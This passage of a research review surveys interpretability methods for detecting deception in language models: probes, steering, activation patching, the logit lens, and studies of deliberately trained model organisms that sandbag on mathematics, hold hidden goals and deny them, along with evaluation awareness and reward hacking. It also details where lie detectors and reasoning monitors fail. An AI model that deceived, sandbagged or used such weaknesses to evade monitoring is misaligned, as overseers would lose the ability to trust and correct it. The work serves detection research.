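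*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a probe on the language model Minerva-7B separated true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77, but that ablating the probe's direction changed only three outputs, the same number as a control with an unrelated token. The paper concludes that the probe captures a real representation but misses the mechanism behind the false outputs. That may be right about this direction, but the model could still be using copies of the same information stored along other directions. Jiang's models were far smaller and their tasks artificial, so we can't assume that such copies are equally common in Minerva. Fitting a new probe after the ablation would be an easy way to check whether the information is still there.

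Steering can show that a direction is able to produce a behaviour, as in the experiment where Goel and colleagues restored Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy to 93%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, use steering to look for the causes of misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning. They pick out the autoencoder features whose activations changed most between the original and the fine-tuned model, steer with each one, and have a language model grade the resulting text. Steering with a feature that can cause the misbehaviour should affect the grades much more than steering with one that merely changed during fine-tuning.

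Steering can work in far fewer layers than probing. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover found a deception signal that could be read in 17 to 60 layers but used to steer in only 3 to 9. Steering strength also matters. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that training leaves activations concentrated in a typical region, and that later layers decode them less reliably the further steering pushes them out of it. If so, strong steering may change the behaviour only because it has damaged the model. Good experiments therefore check that the output is still coherent and compare the effect with that of random or unrelated directions, as Fomin and colleagues did with directions for cats and weather.

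### Provoking a failure

The February 2026 preprint *Alignment Via Interpretability* uses patching and substituted activations to look for misalignment layer by layer in publicly available models. It claims that certain intermediate layers encode features critical to the model's decisions, and that perturbing these features consistently brings out reward hacking tendencies, deceptive compliance and misgeneralised instructions, even in models whose behaviour had seemed aligned. It also reports that the internal signatures were stable across random seeds and checkpoints, and proposes them as an early warning before deployment. The abstract gives no effect sizes and mentions no comparison with random perturbations of the same strength, so the claim is hard to assess.

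Even if the experiments are sound, they may not show that the unperturbed models were disposed to fail. Suppose a model cheats whenever some internal score exceeds 10, but the score stays between 0 and 3 in ordinary use. Adding 9 to the score will make the model cheat fairly often. The experiment has found a real mechanism, but one that ordinary inputs never come close to triggering. If ordinary scores sometimes reached 9.5, adding 1 would be enough to make the model cheat, and the same result would be a good reason to worry. Stability across seeds doesn't distinguish between these cases, since a mechanism can be just as stable when ordinary inputs never trigger it.

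The kind of failure matters as well. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the shared features for 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The intervention had made the model favour the word "False", whether or not it was the correct answer. Someone who looked only at the new false answers could mistake this for increased deception. The intervention hadn't restored honesty either, since the model's accuracy under the instruction to deceive was 0.40 and did not rise.

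Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that making a model's outputs more or less truthful shows control over something associated with truthful output, but doesn't show that the model favours a false answer because it will mislead someone. Shkolnikov suggests a test based on a well-known simulation in which a model manages investments and may trade on inside information. If the model has made the illegal trade, denying it protects the gains. If it hasn't, falsely confessing gains nothing. If the model prefers the false answer only in the first case, that would be evidence that it does so partly because misleading the user brings a benefit.

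We could apply this test to perturbations. If a perturbation increases false confessions and false denials by the same amount, it has probably just made the model less accurate. Even if the model clearly preferred profitable lies, that strategy may have come from the prompt or the training data. In Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of open models, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the proposed mechanism, but other interventions gave direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

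However, failures under perturbation can be important even if the intact model never shows them. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) studied pairs of prompts that differ in a detail, such as a negation, that reverses the correct answer. In many models, the middle layers temporarily favour the wrong answer, which Deng calls a wrong-dip, and the late layers correct it. If the late layers are correcting these answers, weakening those layers should expose the mistakes. Deng weakened the last 15% of layers in a Qwen2.5-7B model. On questions about who did what to whom, the answer changed for 29.3% of the items with the largest dips and 3.4% of those with the smallest.

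Developers make similar changes when they compress a model to run it more cheaply. Deng found that large-dip items were also three to seven times as likely to fail under one method of compressing the late layers, but no more likely to fail under quantisation, which stores every weight less precisely. So the perturbation revealed a real weakness that standard tests of the intact model would miss. But the weakness is a disposition to fail after a particular kind of damage. To show that the intact model is disposed to misbehave, a researcher would need natural inputs that produce both similar activations and the misbehaviour. Ideally, they would also show that removing the feature makes the misbehaviour rarer on those inputs.

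### Activations outside the natural range

Interventions can also create activations that no input would produce. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that patching single coordinates will eventually do this for nearly any shape of region that natural activations occupy, the exception being a box aligned with the coordinate axes. For example, suppose all natural activations of some class lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the region.

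They also measured the effect for mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and a method that learns which directions to swap. All three of these common methods moved activations away from their natural distribution. That alone doesn't invalidate the results, because a shift along a direction that the rest of the computation ignores is harmless for many purposes. Changing the first coordinate in our earlier example when *w* = (0, 3) is a shift of this kind.

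The harmful cases involve what the team calls hidden pathways, parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs in a given context and become active only under the intervention. Their example is a network with three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is high enough. The network chooses class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. To turn a B activation into an A, we add the difference-of-means direction for A.

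| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention produced the intended output both times, but for the first B, the entire total came from unit 3, which none of the natural activations switches on. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the direction controls the choice of A, when the intervention had actually triggered a mechanism that the network never uses. Similarly, a perturbation that provokes reward hacking might do so through a mechanism that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

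An intervention can also look harmless in one context and change the behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues added a context value and a third class, C, to the example. With the patched activation, the network still chooses A when the context value is below 0.75, but chooses C above that. With natural activations, it never chooses C when the value is below 1. A researcher who tested only low values would miss the change, and testing every context is infeasible for a real model.

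The correction they propose is to give the intervention a natural target. Suppose we want to change an activation from "honest, about geography" to "lying, about geography". We collect natural activations from cases where the model really does lie about geography, and average them. While learning which directions to swap, we then add a penalty for ending up far from this average:

penalty = ½ × (squared distance to the average) − ½ × (cosine similarity to the average)

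In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this penalty a small weight brought the activations closer to their natural distribution without making the intervention less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty that covers only the causally relevant directions reduced the deviation from 0.032 to 0.007. Interventions with smaller deviations also tended to work better on classes left out of training.

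The team calls this an initial step. The penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful deviations, and a small deviation can still activate a hidden pathway. The correction also needs natural examples of the target state. If no one has seen a model hack its reward, there are no natural reward-hacking activations to average. Researchers would want to provoke the behaviour artificially in this same case.

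Steering raises a similar problem when natural activations lie along a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) took a model whose predictions for the next number centred on 300 and steered its activations in a straight line towards those for 700. When the predictions centred on 500, they were spread much too widely, because the straight line had left the curve of natural activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curve instead, which requires working out the curve's shape first.

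The choice of comparison prompt also matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends corrupting a prompt by replacing key words with similar ones, and gives tentative evidence that some other methods make the model behave abnormally. Setting activations to zero is riskier still. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, treats zeroed activations as outside the natural distribution by construction, and uses them where no contrasting pair of inputs is available.

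### The choice of layer

A probe that works well at one layer may fail at another, and the best layer can differ between models. The clearest evidence comes from probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use, which could let it behave well only when tested. Two studies built these probes from the same 203 pairs of prompts, using the difference-of-means direction at every layer. They then measured how well each direction separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances.

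Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that the signal follows a power law, so each doubling of a model's size multiplies the signal by the same factor. They measured the signal as how far the AUROC was from 0.5 at each model's best layer, using 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. In most models, the best layer was in the early to middle part of the network.

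Manek (2026) then tested more sizes within each family in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. The table gives the results for 11 models. Depth runs from near 0 at the start of the network to 1 at its end. The last column shows how often each model was right when asked directly whether a prompt was an evaluation, where guessing gives 0.5.

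| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| | 3 | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| | 7 | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| | 14 | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| | 32 | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| | 9 | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
| | 27 | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
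| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| | 3 | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

In the Qwen and Gemma families, the best layer moves from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones. The smallest Qwen model is an exception, and the evidence for the shift in Gemma comes from a single model. The AUROCs don't follow a power law, as they go up and down with size in Qwen and fall with size in Gemma.

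This limits the earlier result but does not overturn it, because the two main analyses have no models in common. Chaudhary and colleagues left out Qwen because they suspected that its training data included benchmark questions. Manek checked for memorisation in two ways and found no sign of it, but the models may still have been trained on text about AI evaluations more generally. The earlier study also had exceptions. Gemma-3-27B, whose best layer was the third, departed from the trend, and one model's AUROC varied substantially with the template used to format its prompts. A power law may describe the models that Chaudhary and colleagues chose, but it is a weak basis for predicting results for new models.

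The shift to early layers also probably does not mean that larger models recognise tests sooner. Qwen 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is the first layer, and Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step. At that point in the first layer, no information has passed between tokens, so each vector depends only on its own token. The probe's score is an average over the prompt, so it can depend only on which words the prompt contains. The AUROC of 0.754 at this layer therefore reflects a difference in wording between the two sets of prompts. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly and make it available earlier. A simpler explanation for this model is that the probe direction worked less well in later layers, which left differences in vocabulary as the strongest signal.

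The table again shows that a readable signal need not affect behaviour. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC, but its answers were close to chance when asked, though it gave a usable answer only 60% of the time. Similarly, Jiang found that in every pretrained model tested, a probe read the variable best several layers after the layer where ablating the probe's direction did the most damage. Monitoring a concept and intervening on it may therefore require different layers.

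The choice of layer may matter less for deception probes than the examples used to build them. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, far more than the choice of layer did.

### Errors of the logit lens

The logit lens is a way to inspect a middle layer without fitting a probe. It takes the step that normally turns the final activation into token probabilities and applies it to the middle layer's activation, showing which token the model would produce if it stopped there. But later layers may still transform the activation, and information can be stored in directions that the final step doesn't use.

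For example, suppose the final step uses only the first coordinate, and a positive value means the right answer. A middle layer holds (−0.7, 1), and a later layer overwrites the first coordinate with the second, so the model ends up with a value of 1 and answers correctly. The logit lens, applied to the middle layer, gives −0.7, which looks like a clear preference for the wrong answer, but this value was overwritten before it had any effect.

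Deng's measurements suggest that errors of this kind can be large. For Llama, the logit lens gave a wrong-dip of 0.72, while a causal measure gave 0.023. To get the causal measure, Deng copied the middle-layer activation into a neutral prompt, let the model continue from there, and checked which answer it favoured. This tests whether the activation can lead the model to the wrong answer. The causal measure still gave about 0.30 for a Qwen model of similar size, so the dips weren't all artefacts. But comparing the two families by logit lens alone would have been badly misleading.

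One remedy is the tuned lens, which first fits a correction for each layer. Deng found that its readings depended on the fitting data. The dip shrank when the lens was fitted on the test material itself, but returned when it was fitted on general text. The causal measure is also imperfect, because moving an activation into an unrelated prompt can create the kind of unnatural combination that Grant and colleagues warn about. But it uses the model's own later layers to interpret the activation, which the logit lens skips.

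### Combining layers

If the best layer is hard to predict, a detector can use several. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) do this with probes that detect statements a model believes to be false. They take activations from six layers, spread evenly between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. For their simplest detectors, they train a separate probe on each layer and average the scores, leaving out layers where the probe barely separates the training examples.

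Averaging scores across layers helps because part of each layer's error is noise that the other layers don't share. Suppose that at every layer, lies score one standard deviation higher than honest responses on average, with normally distributed noise. One layer then gives an AUROC of 0.76. If the noise at six layers were independent, averaging would divide its standard deviation by √6, or about 2.4, and raise the AUROC to 0.96. But each layer adds to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers share much of their noise. If the noise at any two layers had a correlation of 0.8, averaging all six would raise the AUROC to only 0.78.

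A detector that uses all the layers at once can remove irrelevant information that averaging the layers' scores would keep. For example, if the score at layer 20 reflects only the topic, and the score at layer 40 reflects the topic plus whether the statement is a lie, subtracting the first from the second cancels the topic and leaves the signal for lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two more flexible probes that can learn such combinations. One joins the activations from all six layers before scoring them. The other, the axial probe, is a small transformer that passes information first between tokens and then between layers.

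Their strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated environments where an agent secretly pursues a second task, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. We can't attribute this result to using several layers alone, because the team also assembled 163,016 training transcripts and showed that more training data improved detection. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues report a similar advantage for a detector of harmful content that weights signals from many internal layers. It outperformed open-source safety classifiers that use only the last layer and have 250 times as many trainable parameters.

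Using several layers also protects against relying on a single poor one. Layers from 30% to 90% of the way through the model would include the best layer for Manek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but not the best layers for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which are very early. If the signals in those early layers mostly reflect vocabulary, leaving them out does little harm to a lie detector.

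## Whether detection improves as models grow

Language models can grow in number of parameters (weights) or in capability, meaning how well they do on difficult tasks. The two don't always go together. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines the results of many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Llama-3.3-70B scores 14 on it, while the newer Qwen 3.5 4B scores 27 with about a seventeenth as many parameters.

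Growth in size and capability could each make detection easier. A small model may have one direction that covers false statements, sarcasm and bad grammar, while a larger model has room to represent each separately. A more capable model also stores more facts, so its false statements more often contradict something it has stored. But a capable model can mislead people in subtler ways, for example by leaving out one important fact, and it may detect that it is being tested. Developers also change their training methods between generations, so a new model may represent lying differently from an old one of the same size.

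Whether detection improves as models grow also depends on the test. A detector could do better on larger models when the new examples resemble its training data. It could still fail on text in another style, or on a model that learned to lie during training instead of being told to.

### Recognising false statements

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence on parameter count. Wu and Wei built probes for 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that decided the label, so the probes could not rely on topic or style. For instance, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" is false.

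Wu and Wei measured error as 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect ranking. With a million labels, the error on true and false statements in the Qwen 2.5 family was close to

*E*(*N*) = 0.15 / *N*^0.22

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model's size therefore cuts the error by about 14%. This is slow progress, since halving the error takes a model about 23 times as large. The measured error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest.

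With fewer labels, the error was higher:

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + *D*√*N*)

Here *D* is the number of labels. The final fraction is 1 when there are no labels, which gives an error of 0.5, and it shrinks towards 0 as labels accumulate, faster for larger models. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.68 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.82 for one with 72 billion. With 100,000 labels, it gives 0.90 and 0.94. The formula is typically off by about 0.03, but it suggests that size helps most when labels are scarce, as they usually are for real misbehaviour.

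The same kind of law held for six tasks, including recognising harmful requests, but the rate of improvement varied between model families. Doubling model size cut the error in telling true statements from false ones by 24% in Qwen 3.5 but by only 7% in Ministral 3. Not every concept behaves this way, as the uneven results for evaluation awareness showed.

These experiments tested models on text that someone else had written. Even the sycophancy examples were ready-made conversations in which an assistant agreed with a user's claim. The results are good evidence that larger models represent truth more clearly, but a model can recognise a false sentence without lying.

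Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, came closer to testing deception by using misleading arguments that models had generated. Their probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70–80% accuracy on those above 7 billion. Accuracy exceeded 90% on versions of the larger models that had further training in reasoning but no more parameters. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* also found that larger models gave stronger detectors, and used the detectors to label training data for models with up to 405 billion parameters.

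### Lies that a model is told to tell

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues at AISI tested the effect of capability using 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which is evidence that it knew the answer. They then asked the model each question twice, once after a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once after one that induced lying, for example through pressure, role-play or a direct instruction. They used 64 prompts of each kind, and half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged.

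The team compared four detectors:

| Detector | What it uses | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations at one layer | Follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, with training data that contrasts instructions to be honest or deceptive |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at one layer | Asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and scores the activation at the token where it answers yes or no |
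| Unrelated-questions classifier | Output probabilities | Asks 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the original answer, and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours yes or no |
| Chain-of-thought judge | Text, including written reasoning | Has GPT-5.5 Pro rate from 0 to 10 how likely it is that the model lied, and counts 8 or more as a lie |

The Did-You-Lie probe doesn't need the model to answer its question truthfully. Its training data includes cases where the model lied and then either confessed or denied it, so the probe has to rely on something other than the word "yes". The team trained the first three detectors separately for each model and set their thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary chat.

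This threshold is easy to get wrong. While rebuilding the Apollo probe, Cooney and colleagues found that the original paper's code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score across tokens. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-play responses, down from 96%. The 95–99% detection rates reported by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues are therefore probably too high, at least for role-play.

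The team reports its main results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest responses left unflagged. A detector that flags everything, or nothing, scores 0.5. The team measured the trend with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). For example, if models ranked 1, 2, 3 and 4 for capability ranked 2, 1, 4 and 3 for detection, the correlation would be 0.6. The correlation between the Intelligence Index and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the four detectors and was statistically significant for each.

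So detection of prompted lies does tend to improve with capability. But the trend is a poor guide to any particular model, as some of the team's results show:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Apollo | Did-You-Lie | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
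| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Within the Gemma 4 family, the Apollo probe improved steadily with model size, but the Did-You-Lie probe did worst on the largest model. Kimi K2.6 has the highest index of the models tested, yet both probes did worse on it than on Qwen 3.5 4B.

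The correlation also doesn't isolate capability, because the more capable models tend to be newer and trained differently. This especially affects the judge, whose four lowest scores, between 0.52 and 0.60, were on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, none of which writes out its reasoning before answering. Part of the judge's improvement with capability is therefore probably due to having reasoning to read. Weaker models may also more often ignore an instruction to lie. If so, some of their answers labeled as lies would be honest, and every detector would look worse on those models than it is.

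### Lies learned in training

A model that developers need to worry about will not usually have a system prompt telling it to deceive them. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a flaw, from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One type invented citations when answering questions about AI safety. Another deliberately did badly at mathematics in English but not in other languages. Others assumed the user was male, or female, and tailored their answers accordingly. The remaining types promoted themselves, overpraised Anthropic researchers' work, or avoided helping with anything that might harm animals. When asked, all the models denied what they were doing.

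To build each organism, the team:

1. wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour and telling the model to deny it;
2. had another model generate about 2,000 questions, and recorded the reasoning and answers that the Qwen model gave with this prompt;
3. had a third model make small edits so that the responses fitted the intended behaviour better;
4. removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the Qwen model on the edited responses.

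To check that the denials were lies, the team kept only test responses where the written reasoning showed that the organism believed what it was denying. The training data had included such reasoning, so the organisms might just have learned to write it. The team therefore gave them new tasks where the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. For example, the French for "I was very pleased" depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms built to hold a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of such cases for one Qwen model and 78% for the other. An earlier organism from another group, built to believe that the user was female, still assumed a man 23% of the time. On 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming. Many of the tasks had reasonable answers that didn't depend on the belief, so a response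 that didn't reflect it isn't strong evidence that the organism lacked it.

The detectors that do not read the written reasoning did much worse on these organisms than on prompted lies in the same Qwen models. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
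| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe was almost useless by balanced accuracy, but its AUROC of 0.75 means that lies still tended to score higher than honest answers. This can happen when a threshold set on ordinary chat doesn't suit the new material. Suppose three lies score 3, 4 and 6, three honest denials score 1, 2 and 5, and the threshold is 7. The detector flags nothing, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, even though the lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairings of a lie with a denial. A better threshold would raise the balanced accuracy, but finding one requires labelled lies from the model under investigation, which an auditor usually doesn't have.

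The drop could have come from the fine-tuning or from the kind of lie, since denying knowledge of a user's gender is unlike giving a wrong answer to a trivia question. To separate the two, the team gave an unmodified Qwen model the system prompts about gender they had used to create the organisms, so that it behaved the same way without the fine-tuning. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored only 0.50 and 0.51, so they fail on this kind of lie even when a prompt produces it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, with an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its poor performance on the trained versions probably comes from the fine-tuning. This control covers only the gender organisms, and the same explanation may not apply to the others.

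The judge reached 0.82 on the organisms, but the design favoured it because it reads the same reasoning the team used to verify the beliefs. In one example, the organism reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny it, so the judge had little to infer. No one told the models to hide anything from the judge, either. Its near-chance scores on models without written reasoning may better indicate how it would do on a model that conceals its thinking.

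All 13 organisms were the same size, so the experiment did not test whether trained lies become easier or harder to detect as models grow. The rising trend applies only to prompted lies, and even those results fall short of the strong standard of reliability. The best single-layer detector without access to written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models tested, after the team tried many variations in training data and design.

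### False confessions

Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of many earlier model organisms, raises a different problem because it confesses to things that aren't true. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version 22 yes/no questions about its objectives and training. It falsely answered yes to 4, including whether it had a hidden objective. On 11 other questions about deliberately underperforming, it falsely confessed to 3.

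They also tested a version of the model that another group had trained to exploit biases in reward models. This version denied having been trained to do this, but agreed that it had a secret objective to take over the world. A detector that compares a model's statements with its beliefs is hard to evaluate on a model this confused about itself, because the denial may be a lie or the model may not know about its training.

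Size doesn't seem to explain this. When asked about four of the hidden behaviours from the new organisms, the ordinary Llama model falsely confessed 17.5–20% of the time, compared with 0–2.5% for the two Qwen models, which have fewer than half as many parameters. The even smaller gpt-oss-20b, from OpenAI, made no false confessions on the questions about underperforming. Llama 3.3 also scores much lower than the Qwen models on the Intelligence Index. Greater capability may therefore improve the tests as well as the detectors, by providing models that internally represent their lies as false.

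### A second attempt on the organisms

Better probes detected much of what the first ones had missed. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their multi-layer probes on seven of AISI's organisms and one of their own, all built on the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. They asked each organism whether it had a particular hidden goal. In some cases it did, so denying it was a lie, and in others it didn't. They then asked whether the answer had been truthful, and compared the probe's scores with "Yes" and with "No" filled in as the reply.

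The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms, and 0.63 for the mathematics one. In a separate comparison, two organisms gave the same denial, which was a lie for one and true for the other. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts contained nothing that distinguished the two, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. This is unusually good evidence that a probe detected something about the model and not just the text.

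However, a much simpler method worked as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the team's axial probe. It asks the model whether it was truthful and compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and to denying the lie. Such organisms may deny lying while still giving more probability to admitting it than an honest model would, though one trained more thoroughly to conceal its lies might not. Like Cooney and colleagues, the team kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the written reasoning.

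The probe may have done poorly on the mathematics organism because the organism did not believe that it had the goal. When the conversation already contained an example of the organism underperforming, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The probe also had mixed results on the team's own organism, which secretly promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers but behaved normally towards users of a free service. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for each group, and that the persona for free users does not believe it has a hidden goal. If they are right, questioning a model before release could miss a goal that the model is aware of only in certain situations.

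The closest thing to a test of trained lying at several model sizes uses Chinese models that often give false answers to politically sensitive questions because their developers, rather than safety researchers, trained them to. Researchers collected true and false answers from six such models, and all four types of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But the researchers had used another language model to label the answers from the text alone, and left out the doubtful ones. The probes could therefore have succeeded by recognising false statements, as in the experiments by Wu and Wei, without detecting anything specific to lying.

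Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that nearly all their probes detected sabotage by AI agents better on larger models. The agents in those tests were told to carry out the harmful task, so the trend again concerns prompted misbehaviour. On Kimi K3, one of the three largest models, the simplest probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 and the two most elaborate ones 0.98. Larger models may therefore contain a clear signal that simple probes can't fully use, although the choice of probe made little difference on most of the other large models.

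### New styles and new datasets

A detector can score well on familiar data yet fail more badly on larger models. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters). The training data were factual questions that a system prompt told the model to answer either truthfully or falsely. On held-out questions of the same kind, the AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size, which left almost no room for improvement in larger models.

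Kumar then had the models respond in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child, a robot and a Shakespearean character. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the averages rose to 0.979 and 0.983, which suggests that the earlier gap did not mean deception becomes harder to detect as models grow.

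| Training data | Tested on | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style only | All eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral style and four others | The four remaining styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The larger model therefore already contained a usable signal, and the first probe had relied on something else that happened to work in neutral text. Kumar concludes that the apparent decline with size resulted from narrow training data. This is convincing for these two models, but Kumar didn't repeat the training with added styles on the other two, so it doesn't show that detection improves with size.

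It is also doubtful that the probes detect deception. In 29–41% of the responses labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. A probe that detected false answers would have scored those responses as honest, so its AUROC on these labels could not have been close to perfect. The probes may instead detect the instruction to lie, as Kumar acknowledges. A probe that detects this instruction in any style is more robust than one limited to plain prose, but it may still miss a model that lies without being told to.

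Kumar also ruled out the possibility that the probes merely measured how uncertain the model was about its next token. Removing the part of the scores that uncertainty could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. When Kumar limited the probe to the one direction along which activations varied most, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80, but with five directions it exceeded 0.90 at every model size. Boxo and colleagues also found multiple directions related to deception, about 20 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. If the number of directions generally grows with size, a probe on a large model has more ways to separate its training examples, and it may use directions that don't carry over to other kinds of deception.

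A different dataset is often a harder test for a probe than a different style. In a small experiment, which its author followed up in the LessWrong post *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different*, probes for five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters were each trained on one of three datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (role-play, insider trading and deliberate underperformance) and tested on the other two. The average AUROC was about 0.9 on held-out examples from the training dataset and 0.47 on the other datasets. Probes trained on role-play consistently gave deliberate underperformance lower deception scores than honest effort.

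For the three Llama models, we can compare the effect of size on familiar and unfamiliar data:

| Parameters (billions) | Role-play, held-out examples | Trained on role-play, tested on underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.863 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.908 | 0.221 |
| 8 | 0.936 | 0.157 |

The probes improved with model size on the kind of data they were trained for, but not on the other dataset. In the larger studies, too, the clearest improvements with size are on lies similar to those in the training data or lies that a prompt produces. There is no comparable evidence that size by itself makes a probe generalize from one kind of deception to another, or from lies a model is prompted to tell to lies it is trained to tell.

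The experiment is weak evidence about large models. None of the probed models had more than 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses, so the probed models were processing another model's deception, not lying themselves. The result also depends on how the probe combines tokens. In the follow-up, the 3-billion-parameter model's AUROC on deliberate underperformance rose from 0.221 to 0.577 when the author trained and tested the probe on the last four tokens of each response instead of the average over the whole response. The reversed ranking is therefore partly a product of the method, although 0.577 is still close to guessing.

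*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* offers an explanation for such failures. Its results suggest that probes put most weight on directions that encode surface features of their training data, while the directions that transfer encode the difference between honesty and deception more abstractly. The paper tests a remedy in which a language model looks at the examples that score highest and lowest on each direction and judges whether the direction is about deception in general. The probe is then built from the most promising directions. On an insider-trading dataset, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one built with the best directions, but on deliberate underperformance it closed only 25%.

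## Detection on real traffic and in audits

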